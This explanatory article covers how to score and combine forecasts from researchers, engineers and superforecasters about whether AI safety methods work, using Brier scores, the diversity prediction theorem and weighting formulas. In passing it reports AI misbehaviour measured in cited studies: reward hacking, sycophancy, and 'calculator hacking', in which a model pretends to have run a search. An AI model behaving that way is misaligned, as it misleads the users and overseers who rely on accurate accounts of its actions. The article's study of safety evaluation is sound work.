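# Combining forecasts from researchers and engineers to predict which AI safety methods work

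## The forecasting question and how forecasts are scored

An AI safety method is meant to reduce an AI system's harmful or unintended behaviour, or the resulting harm. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and using a second model to check its output for signs of deception. People hold opinions about whether a method will work long before anyone tests it at scale, and forecasting research offers a way to use those opinions. Each person states a probability, someone later records what happened, and a score measures how far the probability was from the outcome. An organiser can also combine several people's probabilities into a pooled forecast, such as their mean or median. Whether the pooled forecast is better when it mixes people with different training, such as safety researchers and engineers, is a narrower and much less settled question.

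Suppose a laboratory has ten proposed methods against deception but only the budget to test two of them in full training runs, so it must choose among 45 possible pairs. It asks its staff which methods will work, and they disagree.

On small models, a laboratory could test every method instead of forecasting which ones will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and test training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour. Each test took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the agents tested between 44 and 221 methods per kind. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for human researchers, so at that scale a panel's opinion can cost more than the experiment. A laboratory can test fewer methods in large training runs. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026)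 describes an earlier project of the same sort at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which tried one idea from the project on its production training system.

### What "works" can mean

Nobody can score the staff's forecasts until someone defines what it means for a safety method to work. At least three definitions are in use, and they require different evidence.

**Does method A beat method B on a benchmark?** A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which idea in each pair won on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and they compared ideas only within one paper, because settings differ between papers. The laboratory's version might be "Will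 method A show less deception than method B on at least three of these five benchmarks?" The most common labelling error was getting the direction of a win wrong. For example, a high attack success rate is a win in a paper about attacks but a loss in a paper about defences. Over four rounds of checking, the share of pairs that reviewers found to be mislabelled fell from 11% to 2.5%.

A method can win by a tiny margin, and a forecaster who is good at picking winners can be very bad at predicting how much they win by. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) poses the harder task of predicting the score itself, for 288 machine-learning ideas with measured results.

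**Does the method reduce a named failure by a stated amount?** This needs a unit and a threshold. Chen, Wen and Kirchner measure the share of the available improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

If a model answers honestly 60% of the time before the method and 80% after, with 100% as the optimum, the method has closed half the gap. The score combines three to five benchmarks by geometric mean, so the total is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. Any method that clearly damages the model's general abilities is disqualified. The threshold used in a forecasting question matters a great deal. The best method the agents found closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting the letter of a goal), but only 26% for sycophancy (agreeing with the user against the truth) after 221 attempts. A threshold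 of 40% would have been easy to reach for reward hacking, but none of the agents' methods would have reached it for sycophancy.

A statistical test alone is a poor threshold for deciding whether a model's behaviour has changed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, study whether training on a given dataset will make a misbehaviour more common. With 200 test questions and 20 answers to each, a shift of about half a percentage point can pass the usual significance test. They therefore also require the shift to exceed a minimum size, which they set from how much the same model's behaviour shifts when they train it on harmless material. A question about a safety method can apply the same rule to decreases in misbehaviour.

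Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show how to check whether a reduction in misbehaviour holds after release. The OpenAI team took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in 20 categories. They froze the automatic graders and the predictions, then ran the same graders on real traffic after release. One category was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2. These predictions came from simulation, but the same procedure could also settle forecasts made by people. A question about a safety method would also need fixed dates and a comparison, such as some traffic without the method. The dates matter because misbehaviour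 rates often varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the next.

A single method can succeed under one reading and fail under another. Anthropic's earlier project studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising something smarter than themselves. On a scale where 0 means the strong model only matches its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full potential, two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week and the AI agents reached 0.97. The agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks that were not used to develop it. In production training of Claude Sonnet 4, it gave no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic attributes this partly to a crude early trial, which is fair, since a test of a single idea is weak evidence. In a more successful later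 attempt, a method found by an AI agent closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with the 72% Anthropic measured for the released model. That trial covered only the ten misbehaviours the agent was working on.

Panel members can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. If a researcher gives a method a 70% chance of working with benchmarks in mind, and an engineer gives it 20% with release in mind, both may be right, but their average of 45% is not a forecast for either question.

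### Who forecasts, and how each might go wrong

A forecaster type is a group whose members share training and information, so their errors are more correlated with each other than with outsiders' errors. Three types matter here. The reasons below for expecting each type to err in its own way are hypotheses that nobody has tested on safety methods.

Safety researchers design and study the methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a workable entry rule for their human comparison group, requiring at least a year of technical safety work and a paper on one of the misbehaviours in question. The hypothesis is that researchers overrate clever ideas, and there is a little support for it. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, most of whom had published on the topic they judged, and gave special attention to pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost. The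 researchers often picked the complex idea anyway. This suggests that they favour complexity, but it doesn't show how much this hurts their forecasts over all pairs, because anyone who favours complexity will do badly on pairs chosen this way. Most of these researchers were also not safety specialists, though alignment was one of the five topics.

Engineers train and run the systems, so they may know things that no paper contains, such as which tools behave differently in service. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking, to differences between the test environment and the real one. Without those differences, their worst miss for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The OpenAI team has since repaired the pipeline mismatch it suspects was the main cause. An engineer might have anticipated those differences.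 The hypothesis about engineers' errors is that they mistake "hard to install here" for "does not work", and so underrate methods whose problems a few weeks of effort would fix.

Superforecasters are generalists picked for an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which gave the title to its top 2% of forecasters each year. The project was a research team in a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Superforecasters have practice with probabilities but usually know little about machine learning. They might rely too much on how similar projects have generally turned out and miss the detail that makes one method different.

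The categories of researcher and engineer overlap, since many safety researchers also train models. An organiser has to assign people to groups before seeing any forecasts, or will tend to choose groupings that make the results look tidier.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to a question with a fixed rule for settling it. Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

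$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Here are two invented forecasters on three questions about one method.

| Question about method A | Outcome | Researcher | Squared gap | Engineer | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats method B on most of five benchmarks | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
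| Closes at least 40% of the gap on deception | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reduction still present 30 days after release | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.18** | | **0.15** |

The researcher was closer on two of the three questions but has the worse score, because one confident wrong forecast outweighs the other two. Three questions are very little evidence. If the reduction had lasted, the researcher would have scored 0.05 and the engineer 0.35.

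The squared gap has a useful property: honesty is the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Prizes can spoil this. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, noticed that superforecasters became overconfident in the last days before a question closed. They suspect that some of them shaded 5% down to nearly nothing, accepting an occasional disaster for a better chance of coming first.

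A Brier score is also hard to interpret without the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. In the test set of Chen, Lee and colleagues, about 22% of the forecast misbehaviours appeared. Someone who said 22% every time would score about 0.17 there without reading any of the datasets. A score of 0.20 on those questions is therefore worse than always forecasting the base rate, although it is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

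Two people can get the same score for different reasons, and pooling helps with some of these more than others. Satopää and colleagues separate bias, noise and information. Bias is error that points the same way on average over many questions. Noise is variation in a forecast that is unrelated to the outcome, and information is variation that tracks it. Their example asks whether two flips of a fair coin will both land heads. Someone with no other knowledge should always say 0.25, the base rate, for an expected Brier score of 0.188. Someone who sees the first flip has information, so they say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads, and their expected score is 0.125. Someone who wrongly thinks heads comes up 60% of the time is biased, always says 0.36 and scores 0.200. Someone who mistakes a flip of an unrelated coin for the first flip also says 0 half the time and 0.5 half the time. Their forecasts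 have the right average and look the same as the informed person's, but their expected score is 0.25 because the variation is noise.

The example also shows the limits of calibration, because the person who always says 0.25 is perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose two methods out of ten.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give a reason to care about the Brier score in practical decisions. If nobody knows how sure a decision-maker must be before acting, and every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then the forecasting method with the best Brier score also yields the best decisions on average. But the laboratory will test two methods however low the forecasts are, so only the ranking of the methods matters to its choice. A forecaster who is 15 points too high on every method would pick the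 same two without that bias, despite having a worse Brier score. A trial of panels should therefore record which two methods each panel would have chosen, as well as its score.

### The test for a mixed panel

In the table above, the mean of the two forecasts is 0.75, 0.65 and 0.45, which scores 0.129, better than either the researcher or the engineer alone. The improvement comes from adding a second forecast, which could also have come from someone with the same background. For example, a second invented engineer who forecasts 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.137 alone, and the mean of the two engineers' forecasts scores 0.113, better than the mixed pair.

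Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise in the geopolitical tournament data. Any extra forecaster helps reduce noise, whatever their training, so a panel of twelve from three professions has an advantage over a panel of four from one because of its size alone. Beating the average individual is even weaker evidence that mixing professions helps. With squared errors, the mean forecast can never score worse than the average of its members' scores, so a mixed panel will do at least that well even if the mix adds nothing.

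The standard for a mixed panel is therefore the best single-type panel of equal size. For panels of $n$ people, with $R$ for safety researchers, $E$ for engineers and $S$ for superforecasters, it is

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{mixed}}(n) < \min\{\text{Brier}_R(n),\ \text{Brier}_E(n),\ \text{Brier}_S(n)\}.$$

All four panels must answer the same questions from the same materials. The organiser must pool each panel's forecasts by the same rule, including any extremizing (moving the pooled probability further from a reference point, usually 50% or the base rate).

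If the organiser picks the best single type of forecaster after seeing the scores, luck influences the choice, and the benchmark for the mixed panel ends up too high. Wen and colleagues, for example, chose the strongest researcher for each topic using the same pairs they were scoring, and rightly call the result a ceiling. The opposite error is to try several mixtures and report only the winner, which overstates how well the mixed panel does. An organiser can avoid both errors by choosing the best single type and the make-up of the mixed panel on one batch of questions, then comparing them on a fresh batch.

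## When averaging cancels errors

A mixed panel can beat the best single-type panel only if the groups' errors partly cancel, and a short piece of algebra shows when they do. Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, calls it the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose $n$ people estimate a quantity whose true value is $\theta$. Person $i$ says $s_i$, and $c$ is the mean of all the estimates. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2.$$

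The squared error of the mean estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. Page calls that variance "diversity", but it measures only how far apart the estimates are. By this measure, three engineers who disagree are more diverse than a researcher and an engineer who both estimate 12.

To prove it, write each person's error as $s_i-\theta = (s_i-c)+(c-\theta)$ and square both sides:

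$$(s_i-\theta)^2 = (s_i-c)^2 + 2(s_i-c)(c-\theta) + (c-\theta)^2.$$

Averaging over everyone removes the middle term, because the gaps between the estimates and their mean add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives the theorem. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that this is Pythagoras's theorem in $n$ dimensions. It holds for any list of numbers, including random ones.

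Page's main example is Francis Galton's 1907 study of a fairground contest to guess the weight of an ox. The squared error of the mean guess (0.6) equals the average squared error of the individual guesses (2,956.0) minus the variance of the guesses (2,955.4). A typical guess was about 54 pounds off, while the mean of all the guesses was less than a pound off.

### Bracketing

Suppose a safety method will cut a model's harmful answers by 10 percentage points. Three safety researchers forecast cuts of 18, 20 and 22 points, and their mean of 20 has a squared error of 100. Three engineers forecast 2, 4 and 6, and their mean of 4 has a squared error of 36. The mean of all six forecasts is 12, with a squared error of 4, because the researchers' overestimates and the engineers' underestimates partly cancel.

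Now suppose the engineers had said 14, 16 and 18. They would be as accurate as before, and their mean would still have a squared error of 36. But the mean of all six forecasts would be 18, with a squared error of 64, so the laboratory would have done better to ignore the researchers' forecasts.

| | Engineers say 2, 4, 6 | Engineers say 14, 16, 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the six people | 70.7 | 70.7 |
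| Variance of the six forecasts | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| **Squared error of the pooled forecast** | **4** | **64** |
| Squared error of the researchers' mean | 100 | 100 |
| Squared error of the engineers' mean | 36 | 36 |

The difference comes from whether the engineers guess above or below the true value. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, use the term bracketing for cases where two estimates fall on opposite sides of the true value. Its effect is clearest with absolute rather than squared errors. In both versions of the example, the six people are 8 points off on average. The pooled forecast is 2 points off when the engineers guess low and 8 points off when they guess high, so in the second case averaging gains nothing over the average member. Larrick and Soll found that people often expect this second result everywhere, believing that the average of two judges'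 estimates is only as accurate as the average judge.

Bracketing is necessary but not sufficient for a pool of two groups' means to beat the better group. If the researchers are $a$ points too high and the engineers $b$ points too low, an equal mix is off by $|a-b|/2$, which is smaller than $b$ only when $a$ is less than $3b$. Suppose the engineers' mean had been 7, only 3 points low. An equal mix with researchers who are 10 points high gives 13.5, which is 3.5 points off and slightly worse than the engineers alone. Giving the engineers more weight would raise the $3b$ limit.

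The theorem therefore guarantees only that the mean is more accurate than the average member. Most members can still be more accurate than the mean. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied a long-running survey in which professional economists forecast US economic indicators. In one forecast of national output, 85% of the 39 economists came closer than their mean did, because four others were far off and pulled the mean away from the true value.

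The outcome of a yes/no question is 0 or 1, so two probabilities can never fall on opposite sides of it. On any single question, the mean of a researcher's and an engineer's probabilities is therefore worse than whichever of the two was closer. The mean can still beat both forecasters over many questions if each is closer on some of them. This happened with the invented researcher and engineer who answered three questions about one method. Their individual Brier scores averaged 0.165, and pooling improved on that by 0.036, the average variance between their probabilities. The two invented engineers disagreed less, but their pool did better still because the second engineer was a better forecaster than the researcher.

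Bracketing applies to yes/no questions if the target is the probability that the evidence supports. Suppose a method's true chance of passing a test is 50%, the researcher says 70% and the engineer says 30%. Each forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.29, while their mean has 0.25, the lowest possible without more information. If the engineer had also said 70%, averaging would not have improved the score.

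### Other ways of measuring error

The algebra above uses squared error, and a laboratory may care about something else. Pettigrew (2023), in *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I*, separates two results that people often run together. The weaker one is that the mean does better than the average member. This holds for any measure of error that is strictly convex, which means that the penalty for a blend of two different forecasts is always smaller than the same blend of their two penalties. The stronger result is the exact equation with its three terms. David Pfau had shown in 2013 that it holds for a family of measures called Bregman divergences, and Pettigrew proves that it holds for no others. To build one, take any smooth curve $\varphi$ that bends upward and measure how far the curve at the forecast $x$ lies above its own tangent at the truth $y$:

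$$d_\varphi(x,y) = \varphi(x)-\varphi(y)-\varphi'(y)(x-y).$$

With $\varphi(x)=x^2$ this is squared error. With $\varphi(x)=x\log x$ it is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory.

Some natural measures of error are not convex, and for them even the weaker guarantee fails. Suppose a laboratory will adopt a method if it expects a cut of at least 8 points, and the true cut is 10. Three people forecast 9, 9 and 0. Two of the forecasts would lead to the right decision, but the mean of all three is 6, which would lead to the wrong one.

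### Does more disagreement mean a better pool?

More disagreement doesn't necessarily improve a pooled forecast, even though the theorem subtracts variance from the average individual error. Both terms depend on the same forecasts, so changing one usually changes the other. Romaniega gives an example with two forecasters and a true value of 0.5. When their variance rises from 0.04 to 0.14, the squared error of their mean rises more than fortyfold, from 0.0025 to 0.1056, because the new forecasts are much worse individually. He also notes that making the members accurate enough guarantees an accurate pool, whereas a very large variance is possible only if the members are very wrong. This is because the squared error of the mean can't be negative, so variance can never exceed the average individual error.

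Romaniega accuses Page of this mistake, quoting a lecture in which Page said that a large collective error requires low diversity. Romaniega is right about the lecture, but he also cites a book in which Page warns that choosing the three most diverse people makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate. They don't disagree about the theorem. Recruiting a second profession to a panel helps only if its members forecast well enough that the disagreement they add outweighs any increase in average individual error.

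Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether groups whose guesses vary more have more accurate averages. They asked 105 students to guess the number of candies in a jar, and 139 to guess the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. They drew 10,000 random groups from each set of guesses and compared each group's spread with the error of its mean. For the candies, the correlation was between −0.005 and 0.07, depending on group size. For the strip, it ran from 0.28 in groups of ten to −0.11 in groups of sixty. If disagreement reliably made the mean more accurate, these correlations would be strongly negative. However, the random groups all came from the same pool of guesses, so they are not independent trials.

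Reia and Fontanari avoided that weakness by using about 200 survey rounds, with an average of 37 economists in each. Errors tended to be larger in rounds where the forecasts were more spread out. The correlation was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four. This doesn't show that diversity hurts, because they found the same pattern in simulated forecasters who had no bias, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44. Economists disagree more on hard questions and also make larger errors on them. Neither study varied who was on the panel, so neither shows what would happen if an organiser replaced half of the economists with people who have different training.

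The survey is more informative about pooling within one profession. Over 8,650 forecasts of ten indicators, the mean beat every economist in 1.7% of cases and beat most of them in 66.8%. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated unbiased forecasters who had the same spread, those figures rose to 16.3% and 99.8%. Real economists tend to err in the same direction. Reia and Fontanari call this bias, but they tested each forecast separately, so they can't distinguish a persistent bias from a surprise, such as a sudden recession, that all the economists missed. Averaging more economists' forecasts corrects neither kind of error.

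Page's strongest example of a pool that beat its best member comes from the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the film company's recommendation system. One team built 107 models. The best improved on the system by 6.8%, and the combination by 8.4%. The contestants had six years of ratings from half a million users to work out how to combine their models, but an organiser who pools opinions on safety methods will have a few dozen settled questions at most.

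### A different claim about problem solvers

People often cite the diversity prediction theorem together with a claim by Lu Hong and Page that diverse groups outperform groups of the most able. That claim is about searching for solutions and doesn't involve averaging. In their computer experiment, Hong and Page created many artificial problem solvers with different methods, ranked them, and compared a team of the best 20 with a team of 20 chosen at random. When one solver got stuck, another tried to improve on its answer, and the team stopped when none of them could. The random team almost always won by a wide margin. Page says this requires a hard problem and solvers who are all competent and use really different methods.

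Romaniega illustrates the mechanism with a small example. A problem has four possible solutions, ranked *a* to *d* from worst to best. One solver can only improve *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, and another can only improve *b* to *c*. Starting from *a*, neither can reach *d* alone, but together they can.

Romaniega objects that the conclusion is mostly built into the assumptions. The theorem assumes that solvers never make an answer worse, that someone can always improve an imperfect answer, and that the best solver sometimes fails. Given these assumptions, a large enough random team is bound to win. He proves a rival theorem in which the able team beats the diverse one, but that result depends just as much on its assumptions, since he gives the diverse team a member who sometimes makes an answer worse.

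Whoever is right, Hong and Page's result does not carry over to forecasting. The solvers in their model all recognise a better answer when they see one, so one good idea is enough. Forecasters can't check a probability until the outcome is known, and if only one forecast is correct, averaging dilutes it with the others. The argument may be a reason to have researchers and engineers invent safety methods together, but not to average their predictions.

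### Bias, information and noise as numbers

What a mix can gain depends on how much of each group's error comes from bias, from noise and from missing information. The bias-information-noise model of Satopää and colleagues estimates all three. It assumes that all the clues that bear on an event, including those nobody has seen yet, add up to a hidden quantity $Z^*$. This follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. A forecaster picks up some of the clues, misses others and mistakes some irrelevant facts for clues. What they make of it all is a second normally distributed quantity, $Z$. The three components are

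$$\text{bias } \mu = E[Z]-E[Z^*], \qquad \text{information } \gamma = \mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*), \qquad \text{noise } \delta = \mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*).$$

The forecaster then states the probability $\Phi\!\left(Z/\sqrt{1-\gamma}\right)$, where $\Phi$ converts a position on the normal curve into a probability. Information ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means omniscience. The model assumes that people don't know their own bias and noise, because they would otherwise correct for them. It also treats overconfidence as a kind of noise and uses "bias" only for leaning towards yes or no.

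Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts that people in the Good Judgment Project made 30 days before each question settled. They coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Forecasters who worked alone without training had a bias of 0.46, information of 0.34 and noise of 0.91. A forecaster with that bias but no information or noise would answer 33% to every question.

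The project had randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability and some to teams that debated their forecasts online. It had also put its superforecasters in separate teams. The table gives the share of the comparison group's Brier score that each change removed, by component. The three components interact, so Satopää and colleagues averaged over every possible order of changing them.

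| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone: training against none | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| With training: teams against working alone | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecaster teams against ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

The tutorial taught people to start from base rates and avoid well-known biases, but nearly all of its benefit came from making forecasts less noisy. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, perhaps because the organisers had warned the teams about groupthink and told them to address opposing arguments. The superforecasters' row is weaker evidence about causes because the project chose them for their record, which excluded anyone with noisy forecasts. Across the comparisons, the model implies that removing all noise would cut the Brier score by about half, with the rest split between bias and missing information.

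In these estimates, mixing people who worked alone with people in ordinary teams would do little to reduce bias, because both groups overestimated the chance of change. The superforecasters underestimated it very slightly, by an amount that the data can't distinguish from zero. If safety researchers overrate new methods and engineers underrate them, their values of $\mu$ would have opposite signs, and a mixed panel could gain a lot. That pattern is still a guess, and testing it takes many questions. In simulations with 100 questions, the fitting procedure typically missed the true parameter values by less than 0.14. An organiser would learn very little about $\mu$ from a trial with a dozen questions.

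### What averaging repairs

One of Page's slides has a formula that separates the errors averaging removes from those it leaves. If $B$ is the average bias of $n$ forecasters, $\mathrm{Var}$ the average variance of their individual forecasts and $\mathrm{Cov}$ the average covariance between pairs of them, the expected squared error of their mean, for a fixed true value, is

$$B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\mathrm{Cov}.$$

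Adding forecasters to a panel shrinks only the error from their independent scatter, not the error from a bias they share. Suppose each researcher overstates the effect of safety methods by 8 points on average, with independent scatter of variance 36. One researcher has an expected squared error of 64 + 36 = 100. The average of twelve researchers has an error of 64 + 3 = 67, and adding more can't bring it below 64. Replacing six of the twelve with engineers who understate effects by 8 points on average, with the same scatter, cancels the biases and leaves an error of 3. But if the engineers also overstate effects, by 4 points, the mixed panel has an error of 36 + 3 = 39, compared with 16 + 3 = 19 for twelve engineers.

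The same floor appears in the students' real guesses about the candy jar. Their mean guess was 531, 16.5% below the true count of 636. Nobre and Fontanari found that a random group of five had the best chance of coming within 5% of the truth, at 14%. Groups of twenty or more did worse than one student picked at random, because the average of a larger group is more likely to be close to the overall mean, which was too low. Bigger groups were always better for the paper strip, where the overall mean was only 1.8% too low.

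Two unbiased engineers with independent, symmetric errors will bracket the truth, meaning their forecasts fall on opposite sides of it, half the time by chance. Soll argues in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, that bracketing is possible only among people with different perspectives, information and training, which is too strong. A second profession is useful when the members of the first are all on the same side of the truth.

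The covariance term is the reason to choose people whose errors aren't correlated. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the best person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, which can favour a less skilled person over a more skilled one. It also concludes that a weighted pool almost always beats trying to pick the best member, even when the members are biased, unless one can identify that member with certainty. In sports-betting data where people made systematically biased predictions, the crowd was not very accurate but still did better than an individual. Each comparison is between a crowd and one person, which is an easier test than comparing a mixed panel with twelve engineers.

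Averaging probabilities can also add bias. In a study of ways to pool forecasts, Satopää and colleagues found that a simple mean improved the Brier score of untrained people working alone by about 0.07 through noise reduction, but worsened it by about 0.02 through more bias and less information. The bias arises because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Noise can only push a forecast near either end inwards, so the mean lands too close to 50%. One remedy is extremizing, which moves the mean away from 50%.

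Losing information is a bigger worry with a mixed panel, because averaging treats every disagreement as noise, even when one forecaster knows more. Suppose five researchers give a method an 80% chance of still working after release, and one engineer, who knows that the test environment lacks a tool users will have, gives it 10%. The mean is 68%, which reflects little of what the engineer knew. Satopää and colleagues suggest giving everyone the same facts before they forecast, so that the remaining disagreement is mostly noise, which averaging handles well. Here, the engineer would tell the researchers about the missing tool before anyone gave a probability.

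## How many forecasters of each type to include

The best way to divide a twelve-seat panel between researchers and engineers depends on how accurate each type is and on the error correlation, $r$, which measures how strongly two forecasters' errors rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. Multiplying $r$ by the standard deviations of the two errors gives their covariance.

### Weighting two groups

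Take one forecast from the researchers and one from the engineers of how much a method will cut harmful answers. Neither is biased. The researchers' error has standard deviation $s_1$ and the engineers' has $s_2$. If the researchers get weight $w_1$ and the engineers get the rest, the expected squared error of the combination is

$$w_1^2 s_1^2 + (1-w_1)^2 s_2^2 + 2w_1(1-w_1)\,r s_1 s_2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w_1$ to zero gives the best weight:

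$$w_1 = \frac{s_2^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}.$$

The formula comes from a 1969 article by Bates and Granger. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than 200 studies, treats that article as the starting point of the field.

Let $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 1.5$, so the researchers alone have a squared error of 1 and the engineers alone 2.25.

| Error correlation $r$ | Best weight on engineers | Squared error at best weight | Squared error of plain average |
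|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | −24% | 0.95 | 1.41 |

At $r = 0.2$ the engineers' best weight is about a quarter, even though their forecasts are clearly worse, and including them lowers the squared error from 1 to about 0.82. At $r = 0.8$ their best weight is negative, because when both groups err, they usually err in the same direction and the engineers err by more. If the researchers forecast a cut of 14 points and the engineers 16, both are probably too high, and the best combined forecast is about 13.5. The weight is negative whenever $r$ exceeds $s_1/s_2$, which is 0.67 here.

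Few organisers would use a negative weight, and those who did would need to be very sure of $r$. If an organiser believed $r$ was 0.2 and gave the engineers 26% of the weight, but $r$ was really 0.8, the squared error would be about 1.17, which is worse than ignoring the engineers.

A plain average needs no estimate of $r$, but it beats the better group only if

$$s_2^2 + 2 r s_1 s_2 < 3 s_1^2.$$

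If the two groups' errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the engineers' errors can be up to 1.73 times the researchers' before averaging does worse than using the researchers' forecast alone. The limit falls to 1.54 at $r = 0.2$, 1.30 at $r = 0.5$ and 1.11 at $r = 0.8$. So two groups that make much the same mistakes have to be almost equally accurate for averaging to help.

### Why more people of one type soon stop helping

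Now consider $k$ unbiased people of a single type. If each has an error variance of $s^2$ and any two have an error correlation of $r$, Page's formula for the error of a mean simplifies to

$$\frac{s^2}{k}\,[1+(k-1)r],$$

which tends to $r s^2$ as $k$ grows. Another way to put it is that $k$ correlated people are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.5$, twenty people are worth 1.9 independent people, and a million are worth just under two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such limits and described them as remarkably low.

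In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026) drew random groups of different sizes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1968 to 2023 and measured the error of each group's mean forecast. The survey has had about 40 participants a quarter since 1990. For economic growth one quarter ahead, groups of five had a squared error 16% below a single forecaster's, and groups of fifteen had one 18% below. For inflation, the reductions were 34% and 39%. The estimated correlations between forecasters' errors were about 0.80 for growth and 0.58 for inflation, so even an unlimited number of such economists would be only as accurate as about 1.25 independent ones on growth and 1.7 on inflation.

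They also proved that the formula works even if some pairs of forecasters are more correlated than others. It gives the exact average over all groups of size $k$ when $s^2$ is the average variance and $r$ is the average covariance divided by $s^2$. Adding an eleventh forecaster gives 1.8% of the improvement from adding a second, whatever the subject. An organiser can therefore use the errors of a small panel to estimate how much a larger one would improve the forecast.

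Changing the panel can't remove the part of this shared error that comes from surprises. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, tried to separate this part by estimating the predictable part of each quarter's growth from the quarter before, then comparing forecasts with that estimate instead of with the outcome. Every pair of forecasters with at least 40 quarters in common still had positively correlated errors, and most correlations were high. But the estimate is crude, and any mistake in it looks like an error that all the economists share, so the true correlations may be lower.

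Figures from other professions look even less promising, but they measure correlations between forecasters' opinions. Those opinions can agree simply because they all track the truth, so the figures aren't directly comparable. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between sports forecasters, 0.82 to 0.96 between economic models and 0.76 to 0.79 between doctors. Thirteen managers and sales staff who forecast *Time* magazine's advertising pages had an average correlation of 0.60.

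The correlation between forecasters' opinions can be very different from the correlation between their errors. In an invented example, a method's effect is the average of two unrelated clues, one from its training results and one from how it fits the live system. A researcher puts two-thirds of the weight on the training clue and one-third on the other, and an engineer does the opposite. Their opinions have a correlation of 0.8, but their errors have a correlation of −1, and the mean of their forecasts is exactly right. Published opinion correlations therefore shouldn't go into the formula for independent experts without a check of the errors.

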